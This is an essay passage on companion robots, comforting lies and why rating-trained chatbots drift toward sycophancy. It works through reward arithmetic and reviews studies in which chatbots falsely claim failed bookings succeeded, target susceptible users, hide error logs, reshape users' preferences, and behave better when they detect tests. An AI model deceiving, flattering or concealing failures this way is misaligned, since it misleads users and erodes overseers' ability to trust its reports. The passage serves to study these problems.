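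One way to tell pretence from belief is to see what a person will give up for the robot. A woman who says goodnight to her robot may well be pretending. If she turns down a weekend at her sister's because the robot would be lonely, she probably isn't, even if she says she knows it's a machine. Van Maris and colleagues mention a related worry, that users who believe a robot has emotions may put its well-being ahead of their own.

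Pretence is a good defence of superficial state deception when the user really is playing along. The widower, for example, can decide to treat the robot's affection as a game. But pretence doesn't justify the lie about Sunday, because he has no other information that would let him see through the robot's answer about his daughter. It doesn't justify a hidden microphone either, because he can't play along with something he doesn't know about.

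### Agreeing to it beforehand

The widower might ask for the comfort in advance. Suppose he tells the robot in January that his evenings are hard enough, and that if there is bad news late in the day, it should say something cheerful instead. If the robot then lies to him one evening in March to keep bad news from him, it is doing what he asked.

The user's permission answers much of the Kantian objection, since the robot is now carrying out his plan rather than someone else's. A desire theorist may also approve, if the user has thought it through properly. But the permission tends to make the robot less comforting. If he remembers giving it, he knows that any cheerful answer might be false, so even the true ones can no longer reassure him. The arrangement works only if he forgets it or manages not to think about it. Users of Nozick's machine likewise don't know, while they are inside, that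 they chose to enter.

Letting the robot keep quiet causes less trouble than letting it lie. He could tell it not to raise bad news after six o'clock, and it could leave his daughter's message until the morning. If he asks directly, the robot can honestly answer "I'll tell you tomorrow," but he will guess that the news is bad.

Consent also depends on the alternatives. The Sparrows think the test for using robots in aged care is whether fully informed older people would choose them. They propose gathering a representative group, giving it time and access to experts on both sides, and letting it vote. The organisers should offer realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer or more public money for care, rather than ask whether people would prefer a robot to nobody. Writing in 2006 about much cruder machines, the Sparrows predicted that older people would reject most of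 the proposed uses, but they admitted that some in early trials had been enthusiastic.

A vote of this kind can show that a policy is acceptable to the people it affects, but it can't replace the widower's own consent, since he might have been in the minority.

### When the truth hurts every time

The best case for a comforting lie comes from dementia. Suppose Ruth asks every evening when her husband, who died six years ago, will be home. If her carer tells her that he is dead, she grieves as if hearing it for the first time. Within an hour she has forgotten the answer but is still upset, and she asks again. If the carer says he is working late, she relaxes and eats her supper.

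Most of the reasons for telling the widower the truth, such as letting him make other plans, don't apply to Ruth, because she can't use it for anything. Even if knowledge is good in itself, it is hard to see how an hour of it does her much good when it causes her such distress. A hedonist will favour the lie. A desire theorist might ask what she would have wanted before she became ill, and some people would certainly have said they never wanted to be lied to about such a thing.

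The carer could avoid both answers by saying, "You're missing him tonight. How did you meet?" Talking about him may comfort Ruth just as much, and the carer has said nothing false. The robot's trick with the photographs also avoided the question, but the widower, unlike Ruth, needed an answer and could have used it. If Ruth keeps asking and becomes frightened, though, changing the subject may not be enough. The lie then seems justified to me, more because of her distress than because of any theory.

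A robot is less well placed than a carer to tell that lie. On an evening when she is lucid, Ruth may ask about her husband because she half remembers that he is dead and wants someone to confirm it. A carer who knows her might see this in her face. A robot that gave its usual answer would make her doubt her memory on one of the few occasions when it was right. A company that sells the same robot to thousands of families also has to decide in advance who is confused enough to be lied to, and a setting meant for Ruth could lead the robot to offer false comfort to the widower, who isn't confused.

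The experiments with Pepper don't help here, because Van Maris and colleagues wanted to study typical ageing and excluded two people for low scores on a test of cognitive function.

According to van Maris and colleagues, Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who has written about robot lies in health care, considers deception acceptable as long as it doesn't betray the user's trust. This condition fits many of these cases. It makes more sense if betrayal depends on what the user was relying on the robot for. If it depended on whether the user found out, a more skilful liar would be more acceptable.

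The widower was relying on his robot to tell him whether his daughter was coming, so both the false yes and the photographs betray his trust, even if he never finds out. Someone who strokes Paro and enjoys its seal noises usually doesn't rely on it to feel anything. Ruth relies on the people around her to keep her safe and calm, and perhaps also to be honest with her. When she can't have both, her carers have to decide which matters more to her.

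## Why might a system rewarded for pleasing people learn to mislead them?

In Isaac Asimov's 1941 short story "Liar!", reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), an assembly fault leaves a robot called Herbie able to read minds. Herbie has to obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids him to injure people or let them come to harm. He tells Susan Calvin, a psychologist at the company that built him, that the colleague she loves is in love with her. He tells Peter Bogert, a mathematician there, that the director has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Neither is true. Bogert insults the director, who suspends him, and Calvin's colleague tells her that he is marrying someone else.

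Calvin works out that the First Law caused the lies. Hurt feelings are a kind of injury, and Herbie can see in people's minds which answer would hurt, so he gives them the one they hope for. He also adapts to his listener, solving an equation for the director but telling Bogert, who is vain about his mathematics, that he knows little of the subject. When the two men question him together about the resignation, any answer would hurt one of them, so he says nothing.

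Today's chatbots have no First Law and can't read minds, but training them on people's ratings could produce much the same behaviour. Pleasure often depends on belief. The widower cheers up on Friday because he believes his daughter is coming, whether or not she is. So a system rewarded for his pleasure gains by misleading him whenever the truth is unwelcome and he won't soon find out.

Well-meaning people face the same temptation. Botond Kőszegi's *Emotional agency* (2006) models an adviser who wants only the best for a listener whose feelings depend on what he expects to happen. If she can't tell him directly what she knows, she leans towards decisions that suggest good news. For example, a doctor might prescribe too mild a treatment so that her patient won't guess how ill he is. Kőszegi shows that, on average, the listener would be better off, and even feel better, if she didn't do this,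 because his hopes depend on the outcomes she is making worse.

It is also hard to tell from people's choices how much they should hear. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much a policy maker should tell a citizen whose welfare depends on his beliefs. They show that this can't be determined from a standard utility function, which economists infer from what people choose. Ratings are a kind of choice too, so they may be an equally poor guide to how much a system should tell people.

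### The lie about Sunday in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. On Friday the widower gives the truth a rating of 3 and false reassurance a rating of 8. On Sunday, when nobody comes, he deducts 6 points if he blames the robot. Let q be the chance that he blames it, and w the weight that training gives to Sunday's rating. On average, the lie is worth 8 − 6wq and the truth is worth 3. Lying therefore pays when:

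8 − 6wq > 3, or equivalently wq < 5/6

If training counts only the present conversation, w is 0 and lying gets more reward than telling the truth, even if he is certain to find out and be furious. The same is true whatever he does on Sunday as long as w is below 5/6, since q can't be more than 1. If Sunday's rating counts in full, lying still gets more reward unless he blames the robot more than about 83% of the time. This table gives the average reward for the lie, compared with 3 for the truth.

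| Weight on Sunday's rating | He blames the robot 20% of the time | He blames the robot 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 2.6 |

The widower will certainly notice that his daughter isn't there, but if the robot mentions a flat tyre, he will probably blame bad luck rather than the robot. Suppose the excuse reduces q from 90% to 20%. With full weight on Sunday, the lie is worth 6.8 instead of 2.6, so training that looks ahead to Sunday could produce a lie with an excuse attached, rather than the truth. Herbie does something similar when Calvin learns about the wedding and he tells her that she is dreaming.

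A hedonist has reason to object to this system too, because it can raise its ratings while reducing its user's pleasure. The widower's misery on Sunday makes his life worse, but it lowers the robot's score only if he blames the robot.

The example leaves out the later benefits of telling the truth. If the widower invited his neighbour to lunch and credited the robot with 4 extra points on Sunday, the truth would be worth 7 at full weight, and lying would score higher only if q were below 1/6. But he would probably credit the neighbour instead.

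Training can't favour a lie that the model never produces. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when it produces one occasionally. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm its user beyond what the facts support, and they study the case in which a user has a false belief and the model endorses it. They consider an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises reward but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The probability of each reply after training is then proportional to:

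original probability × e^(β × reward)

Here e is about 2.72, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the robot lies about Sunday 1% of the time before training, and only Friday's rating counts. The lie earns 5 points more than the truth, so training multiplies the odds of lying by e^(5β). After training, the robot lies 11% of the time if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 1, and more than 99% if β is 2.

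The same formula can make a system more honest. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak training, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average than corrections, and falls if corrections receive higher rewards. It changes little if the model already gives one kind of reply almost every time. Under strong training, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh the average. Whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the raters. When the researchers scored replies with public reward models, agreement received higher rewards on only about 30 to 40% of the prompts.

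### Users who want different things

Some people would rather hear the truth even when it hurts. Let p be the share of users who rate lies 8 and the truth 3, and suppose everyone else does the reverse. A system that lies to everyone gets an average rating of 8p + 3(1 − p), and one that is honest with everyone gets 3p + 8(1 − p). Lying to everyone gets a higher average only if p is more than one half. If most users prefer the truth and the system has to treat them all alike, training will favour honesty.

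A system that can tell users apart does better. It lies to those who like lies, tells everyone else the truth, and gets 8 from all of them. Its average is 5p higher than if it were honest with everyone, which is a gain however small p is. If p is 2%, the average rises from 7.9 to 8. A developer might easily overlook a rise of 0.1, and someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the lies. But the incentive to lie to those users is still strong, because each lie earns 5 points more than the truth would.

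No system can sort its users perfectly. Lying to a particular person raises the expected reward only if he is more likely than not to prefer it. When only 2% of users do, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to make that likely. Sounding lonely wouldn't be enough, though writing "please don't ever give me bad news" might be. Weaker clues can add up, and a companion that remembers months of conversation has plenty of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that targeting emerged at 2% in experiments with simulated users whose descriptions included such clues.

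This calculation assumes that people know when the system is lying to them, or at least recognise flattery. That holds for a man who asks whether he was right to shout at his brother and can tell that the robot is taking his side, but not for the question about Sunday. On Friday, even someone who values honesty will give the false "yes" a high rating, because he thinks it is true. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish between encouraging a bad habit, which only some people reward, and claiming success at something people can't check, which nearly everyone can reward. For questions people can't check, p could be close to 1 even among those who value honesty.

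### Other routes to a higher score

The robot could also please someone who wouldn't like the truth by leaving things out, as it does when it answers the question about Sunday by suggesting photographs. Suppose this suggestion earns 7 on Friday and he never blames the robot for it. If Sunday counts in full and he would blame the robot for a lie half the time, the lie is worth 5 and the suggestion is worth 7. Putting more weight on later ratings can therefore lead the robot to evade the question instead of lying.

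Kőszegi's adviser does much the same when she can prove what she knows. She passes on good news and pretends to know nothing when the news is bad, unless her silence would lead the listener into a very serious mistake. A robot that learns only from ratings has no reason to make that exception unless the mistake would affect its ratings.

A system can also keep quiet about its own failures. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that its user reads. Training rewards hiding the errors unless a log without them makes the user suspicious enough. They call this deceptive inflation, because the user overestimates how well the assistant did. Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In their second example, the user doubts that software was installed if the log doesn't mention it,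 so training rewards the assistant for proving it with a long report that he would rather not have. If the widower's robot fails to order his tablets and doesn't mention it, he may reasonably assume that they are on their way.

Displays of feeling are even harder for later ratings to correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who promises not to report a chatbot and asks whether, just between the two of them, it experiences things. A sycophantic chatbot would confide that there is something there, while a well-calibrated one would say that it can't tell and isn't hiding anything. The user never finds out which reply was right, so q is close to 0, and it makes little difference how heavily training weighs the future.

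The robot could also leave the widower's beliefs alone and change what he wants. It might remark, truthfully, that his daughter's visits tire him, that she is often late, and that he enjoys a quiet Sunday. After a few months he may no longer mind when she cancels, and the robot will earn an 8 for telling him the truth.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. She goes back to fast food and is truly satisfied, although this would have horrified her when she made the request. The case is as awkward for desire theorists as Forrester's desire machine,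 because her desires now fit her life. A hedonist can object if she is likely to become ill.

Looking further ahead can give a system more incentive to influence people in this way. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want. It loses 100 points the first time, but seeing them makes Bob like them, and the system earns 100 points each time after that. It breaks even over two steps and gains over three or more. Yet a system that considers only the next click can offer clickbait that gradually loses the user's trust. Training a system to consider a longer period removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

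Relying on people's original wishes doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. One cautious alternative lets a system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. Bob's earlier and later selves disagree about conspiracy theories, so in his case the system can do nothing. The researchers examined eight possible objectives and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be much use.

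### When the drift should not happen

If the rater had read the daughter's message, he would know on Friday that "yes" was false. Lang and colleagues start from an earlier result that enough comparisons identify the best behaviour when raters see everything and tend to choose what they really value. A company could get closer to full information by giving paid raters the relevant facts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that letting users rate their own conversations makes sycophancy worse, because a mistaken user will prefer the answer that shares his mistake.

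A rater who has read the message and knows the facts could still prefer the kinder reply. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that using more raters might not help, because people who work under the same conditions may share the same bias. It adds that the usual checks on agreement won't remove the problem, since raters will agree with one another if a long shift leaves them all favouring soothing answers.

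Delayed ratings work better if the user can find out what the system knew. Suppose that on Sunday the robot's app showed the widower his daughter's message and the time it arrived. The flat tyre would be useless as an excuse, q would be close to 1, and lying would no longer earn more reward than honesty once w was above 5/6.

Developers could also penalise falsehood separately. Cowie lists increasing people's positive feelings and avoiding deception as two different ethical demands, and a penalty makes the second a separate term in the reward. Suppose only Friday's rating counts, and a checker catches a share d of the lies and deducts k points for each. Lying then scores 8 − dk on average, which is less than honesty scores when dk is more than 5. A penalty of 10 is enough if the checker catches more than half of the lies. The checker should be able to do that for the lie about Sunday, since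 the message is in the robot's memory, but a claim that the widower was right to shout at his brother is much harder to check.

Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. With the widower's fixed ratings, this penalty is 5 points, which makes the lie and the truth worth the same. The robot would then keep lying 1% of the time, as it did before training. The researchers warn that agreement can be implicit and hard to detect, so training may favour replies that the checker misses. A penalty for false statements also wouldn't apply to the trick with the photographs.

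The drift should also stop if something true pleases the user more. The robot could tell the widower that his daughter has cancelled and offer to ring the neighbour about lunch. If he gave this a 9, training would favour it over the lie even if the reward gave no weight to Sunday, provided the model sometimes made such offers during training. Many things people enjoy in a companion, such as jokes, quizzes and music, don't depend on a false belief. The risk is greatest when the truth hurts and the machine has nothing true to say that would comfort the user as much as a lie would.

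### Why nobody has to intend it

The calculation includes no wish to deceive by the robot or its makers. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to calling models sycophants because a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, whereas a model produces text shaped by training and isn't seeking anything. The paper prefers "complacent", but adds that the people who design and sell models can still be sycophants. This is a fair warning against treating a program as a schemer, but changing the word doesn't change the widower's belief that his daughter is coming on Sunday.

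Lang and colleagues adopt a definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A system meets their test for deceptive inflation if, compared with another system, it leads the rater to overestimate its work more and also scores higher. Researchers can check both conditions without deciding whether the system has intentions.

Imitation may also contribute to the behaviour. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, described the cause of sycophancy as unclear. In the research it reviewed, more reinforcement learning had not increased sycophancy, but larger models were more sycophantic, which suggested a sophisticated form of imitation. Imitation doesn't require intent either. People often tell each other what they want to hear, and a model that learns from their writing may do the same before anyone rewards it. In the widower's example,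 that could explain why the robot lied 1% of the time to begin with.

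## Do systems trained to please or comfort become less truthful?

Some systems trained to please or comfort do become less truthful. A chatbot that researchers trained on simulated ratings began to claim it had made bookings that had failed. Other researchers made five models less accurate just by teaching them a warmer tone. The researchers chose the training in both cases, so neither result shows how often this happens in products people use. Newer models also seem to flatter their users less than those of 2024 and early 2025.

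### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, collected new conversations with it, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

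They tested this in four settings. In one, people asked the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see, and users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to discourage them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather, or it asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong. The widower's robot does much the same when it says yes about Sunday or suggests looking at photographs.

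In a therapy setting, invented users described a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. One was a pharmacist who wanted to sell medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

Users in the advice setting were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or skipping their medication. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. After training, the chatbot left out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the political setting, the model already tended to agree with people before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views.

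The booking results are the clearest evidence about truthfulness, because a chatbot can encourage a gambler without saying anything false. All four changes appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost never behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations. The researchers found similar changes in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

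### Targeting a few users

In the first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this was especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so they made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The chatbot could read a short description of each user, which implied either that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' harmful wishes and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

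Those descriptions made the task rather easy, so the researchers also ran versions without them, in which half the users were susceptible. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this difference even faster than it had gullibility. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. The researchers expect these rates to depend on how many users are susceptible, which fits the earlier calculation.

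Developers might not notice any of this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. One of these tests adds the user's opinion to a quiz question and another asks for feedback on poems and arguments, but neither resembles a conversation in which a gambler asks for permission.

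The researchers also let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, although training had never rewarded written reasoning. Such text may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But it suggests that developers can't rely on a model's written claim that it is acting for the user's good.

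### What happened when the researchers tried to prevent it

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was under control.

Filtering worked somewhat better. The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming false successes but talked people out of booking instead. The filter missed this even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them counted as deception. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned from the remaining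 borderline ones to encourage people.

These experiments show that developers should check what a system does in place of lying. A more capable filter might have caught the booking chatbot's evasions, and developers now have far more capable models to use as filters, so the experiments leave open whether better filtering would work.

### Are simulated users realistic?

A sceptic could object that the researchers built the weakness into their simulated users and then found that training exploited it. That criticism is fair for the therapy and advice settings, which don't show how many real people reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues also concede that booking tools don't fail every time and that harmful choices don't reliably lead to happier conversations. They reply that a small susceptible minority would be enough, because the model can learn to treat those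 people differently.

The booking result holds without this defence because the users, like the widower on Friday, couldn't check what they were told. A real customer would find out at the airport and complain, but the simulated ratings ended with the conversation, so the experiment gave no weight to later consequences. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but the training was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. Their work therefore provides little evidence about systems that learn to influence people over months.

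There is some evidence that real people's judgements create similar incentives. El País Uruguay's *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón* describes research published in 2023 by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Replies that matched the user's views were more likely to get good ratings, and people sometimes preferred a persuasive, flattering answer to a correct one. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were real people, but the stakes were lower than in the therapy setting.

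### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later because the new version was too eager to please. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

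OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward and changed its use of memory and newer data. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

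The ratings probably contributed, but the company doesn't claim they were the only cause. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change mattered or how often the model misled anyone. Outsiders can't verify most of this account, but the company had little reason to invent a fault in its own training, and the explanation fits what the simulated experiments found.

Ratings also misled OpenAI when it tested the update, since asking users whether they are pleased is a poor way to find faults in a system that has learned to please them. A small number of users tried the new version before its release and seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests included none specifically for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

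OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it should help less with a lie like the one about the flat tyre.

Withdrawing the update didn't remove the tendency completely. In May 2025, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version, a Canadian recruiter called Allan Brooks spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a discovery with implications for world security. El País Uruguay reports that whenever he had doubts, the chatbot found arguments to keep the story going. His conviction began to weaken when he checked the claims with Gemini, Google's chatbot. One case can't show how common this was.

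### Teaching a model to sound warm

A companion's makers may train it to sound kind without ever training it on ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training for warmth alone affects what a model says. They took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o itself and four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten replies.

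This experiment tests whether learning to sound comforting makes a model less accurate as a side effect. The training taught the models to copy a style and didn't reward them for anyone's pleasure, so the experiment doesn't test a pleasure-maximising machine in the full sense.

After this training, error rates rose on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models had answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the task. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that allowed for differences between models and tasks. A model that got 20 out of 100 medical questions wrong before the training would typically get about 29 wrong afterwards.

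The researchers then added a sentence or two to the questions to see whether the way people wrote made a difference.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
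| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A typical false belief was "I think the answer is London", added to a question about the capital of France. In one illustration in the paper, the user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model's reply states that it is a sphere, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. The user's anger, happiness or closeness to the model didn't make a clear difference. The effect of sadness is particularly relevant to companions because sad people are among those most likely to seek comfort from them.

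The paper's abstract reports a larger increase of 10 to 30 points. None of the averages is close to 30, and those for plain questions are all below 10. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the larger range probably describes particular models under particular conditions. Results did vary by model. In a chart of three models' results, the scale extends to a loss of about 25 points for a Qwen model but only about 6 for GPT-4o. A better guide for a typical warm model is an increase of 7 or 8 points on ordinary questions, and 11 or 12 when the user is sad or mistaken.

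### Was it really the warmth?

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate regardless of the tone it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and the condition. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning itself caused the loss of accuracy.

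The warm models also gave shorter replies, which might have left out necessary facts, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. The models were generally as capable as before, scoring about the same on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

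The training examples may have taught the models more than warmth. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes made a reply vaguer or more agreeable while making it warmer, the models could have learned that too. The cold control doesn't rule this out, and the researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold styles may differ in more than warmth. But a company that rewrote its own training examples this way could run into the same problem.

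Instructing a model to be warm, with no further training, had smaller and less consistent effects, but it still lowered the score of one of the Qwen models by up to 14 points when users stated a false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the cause may be imitation of human writing, in which warmth and honesty often conflict. If so, a companion trained first to sound affectionate and then on its users' ratings could become less truthful through both imitation and reward. None of these experiments tested that combination.

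The warm models' 4.9-point loss on general knowledge shows that they became less accurate, but not that they tend to tell people what they want to hear, since a wrong answer to a quiz question doesn't please the user. The results for false beliefs are better evidence of that tendency, because the researchers changed only what the user believed. They report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's mistake.

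### Do models released since then flatter less?

Published measurements suggest that systems trained to please or comfort do become less truthful. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on a site that collects test results, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5, where lower is better. Two versions of its successor, GPT-5, score 5.2 and 4, reductions of 64% and 72%. A companion table, Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, gives changes of −0.69 for free users and −0.75 for paying users in early tests of GPT-5. These are presumably falls of 69% and 75%, which would mean the improvement also appeared in real conversations.

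Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The increase matters because a model could score better on sycophancy by contradicting people more often, whether or not they were wrong, and that wouldn't leave the widower much better off.

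Anthropic adds that the model's internal representations can apparently distinguish most tests from real use. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but if a model behaves better when tested, tests will overstate its honesty.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18, and that its training discourages it from presenting itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. This isn't evidence about truthfulness, because a chatbot could avoid encouraging emotional reliance and still agree with everything a teenager said.

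Independent tests give more mixed results. Researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 messages in which someone described their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justified it and asked whether they were right. According to БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian report on the study, chatbots challenged the behaviour in about nine cases out of ten. They did worse in morally grey areas, such as telling a partner white lies to avoid a quarrel. In one message, someone had gained their parents' trust by telling them about their siblings' failings with money. Qwen called this healthy and mature, while Claude pointed out several warning signs.

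Those models were at least a year old, and each test was a single question and answer, so the study doesn't show how the latest chatbots behave over a long conversation. БНТ Новини adds that in Google's own tests, even the newest Gemini model falls short of the score Google considers well balanced.

Chatbots may also give way when people argue. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* cites a UNESCO and University College London report that found many models gave correct facts about climate change but quickly abandoned them when users objected. The journalist then argued with ChatGPT using false claims and an invented study. ChatGPT first told her she was partly right, but contradicted her firmly as she went on. When she threatened to leave, it apologised for being "too defensive" without fully conceding the point.

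This was one person's informal test, and another had the opposite result. The French technology site Clubic suggested to ChatGPT the idea of lining a flat with aluminium foil, and complains in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort* that the chatbot was far too accommodating.

The obvious forms of flattery have probably become less common in the main chatbots, but the size of the drop is harder to judge because the companies ran most of these tests themselves and their scores aren't comparable. The tests may also miss the behaviour that matters most, because a model that misled only a few susceptible people could get an excellent average score, as the models in the 2% experiment did.

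### Can a machine be warm and accurate?

Some recent research suggests that warmth and agreement may be separable, so the makers of a companion may not have to choose between comfort and truth. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study presented in October 2026 in which four researchers found distinct representations in language models for flattery, for agreeing in order to please and for agreeing with good reason. They could strengthen or weaken each one without noticeably changing the other two. So in principle, a developer could reduce false agreement and leave the model just as ready to agree when the user is right.

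The study dealt with praise and agreement, which aren't quite the same as warmth, and adjusting a model in a laboratory is different from keeping it honest over months of affectionate conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of kind disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They say it is still an open question whether either would work. In the widower's case, the second method would mean writing replies in which the robot gently tells him that his daughter has cancelled, and training it on those instead of on whatever made him smile.

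### Possible, common or inevitable?

Williams and colleagues showed that a system rewarded for pleasing people can become less truthful, even if it initially behaved well. How common this is depends on the training. The problem appeared in every model they trained on ratings that favoured bad behaviour, and accuracy fell in all five models that Ibrahim's team trained to sound warm. But both teams chose conditions in which they expected to find the problem, so we can't infer from their results what share of companion apps mislead their users, or how often.

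Systems trained to please don't inevitably become less truthful. OpenAI had been collecting ratings for years, but says its main reward kept sycophancy in check until the April update. GPT-5 scored much better on sycophancy than GPT-4o. The earlier results from Shapira's team also suggest that rewards can favour honesty.

The main chatbots seem to have improved because companies measured the problem and worked against it, and a small firm that adapts one of their models for companionship may do neither. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companion apps to keep using fine-tuning methods like the ones in their study. If the original developer makes a model less sycophantic and another company then trains it to be affectionate, the model could lose some of that progress, and the buyer could not detect the loss from the original developer's test scores.

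All these experiments used text. Pepper followed a fixed script and did not learn from the people it met. A robot that learned from its owner's face and voice would respond to signals people give unintentionally. For example, a widower might smile at a lie even if he would never press thumbs-up for it.

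## Does comfort from machines improve people's lives or replace what they need?

Several experiments have found that machines can make people feel better for a while. It is much less certain whether this comfort replaces human company. The main evidence that it does comes from people who chose how much to talk to a chatbot, and some of them may have talked to it a lot because they already had little company. Researchers have better evidence for a narrower danger. People were less willing to make peace after discussing a quarrel with a chatbot that took their side than after discussing it with one that didn't.

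### What substitution would look like in data

The widower described earlier, who enjoyed his robot's quizzes, gave up playing cards and seldom rang his daughter, was an example of hedonic substitution. In data, such a case would appear as a better mood soon after he got the robot, followed by less time with other people, less effort to mend quarrels, or more difficulty doing without the machine. Researchers need to find both the better mood and one of these later changes, because a better mood alone could be a harmless pleasure, and a man may see fewer people because he is ill or a friend has moved away.

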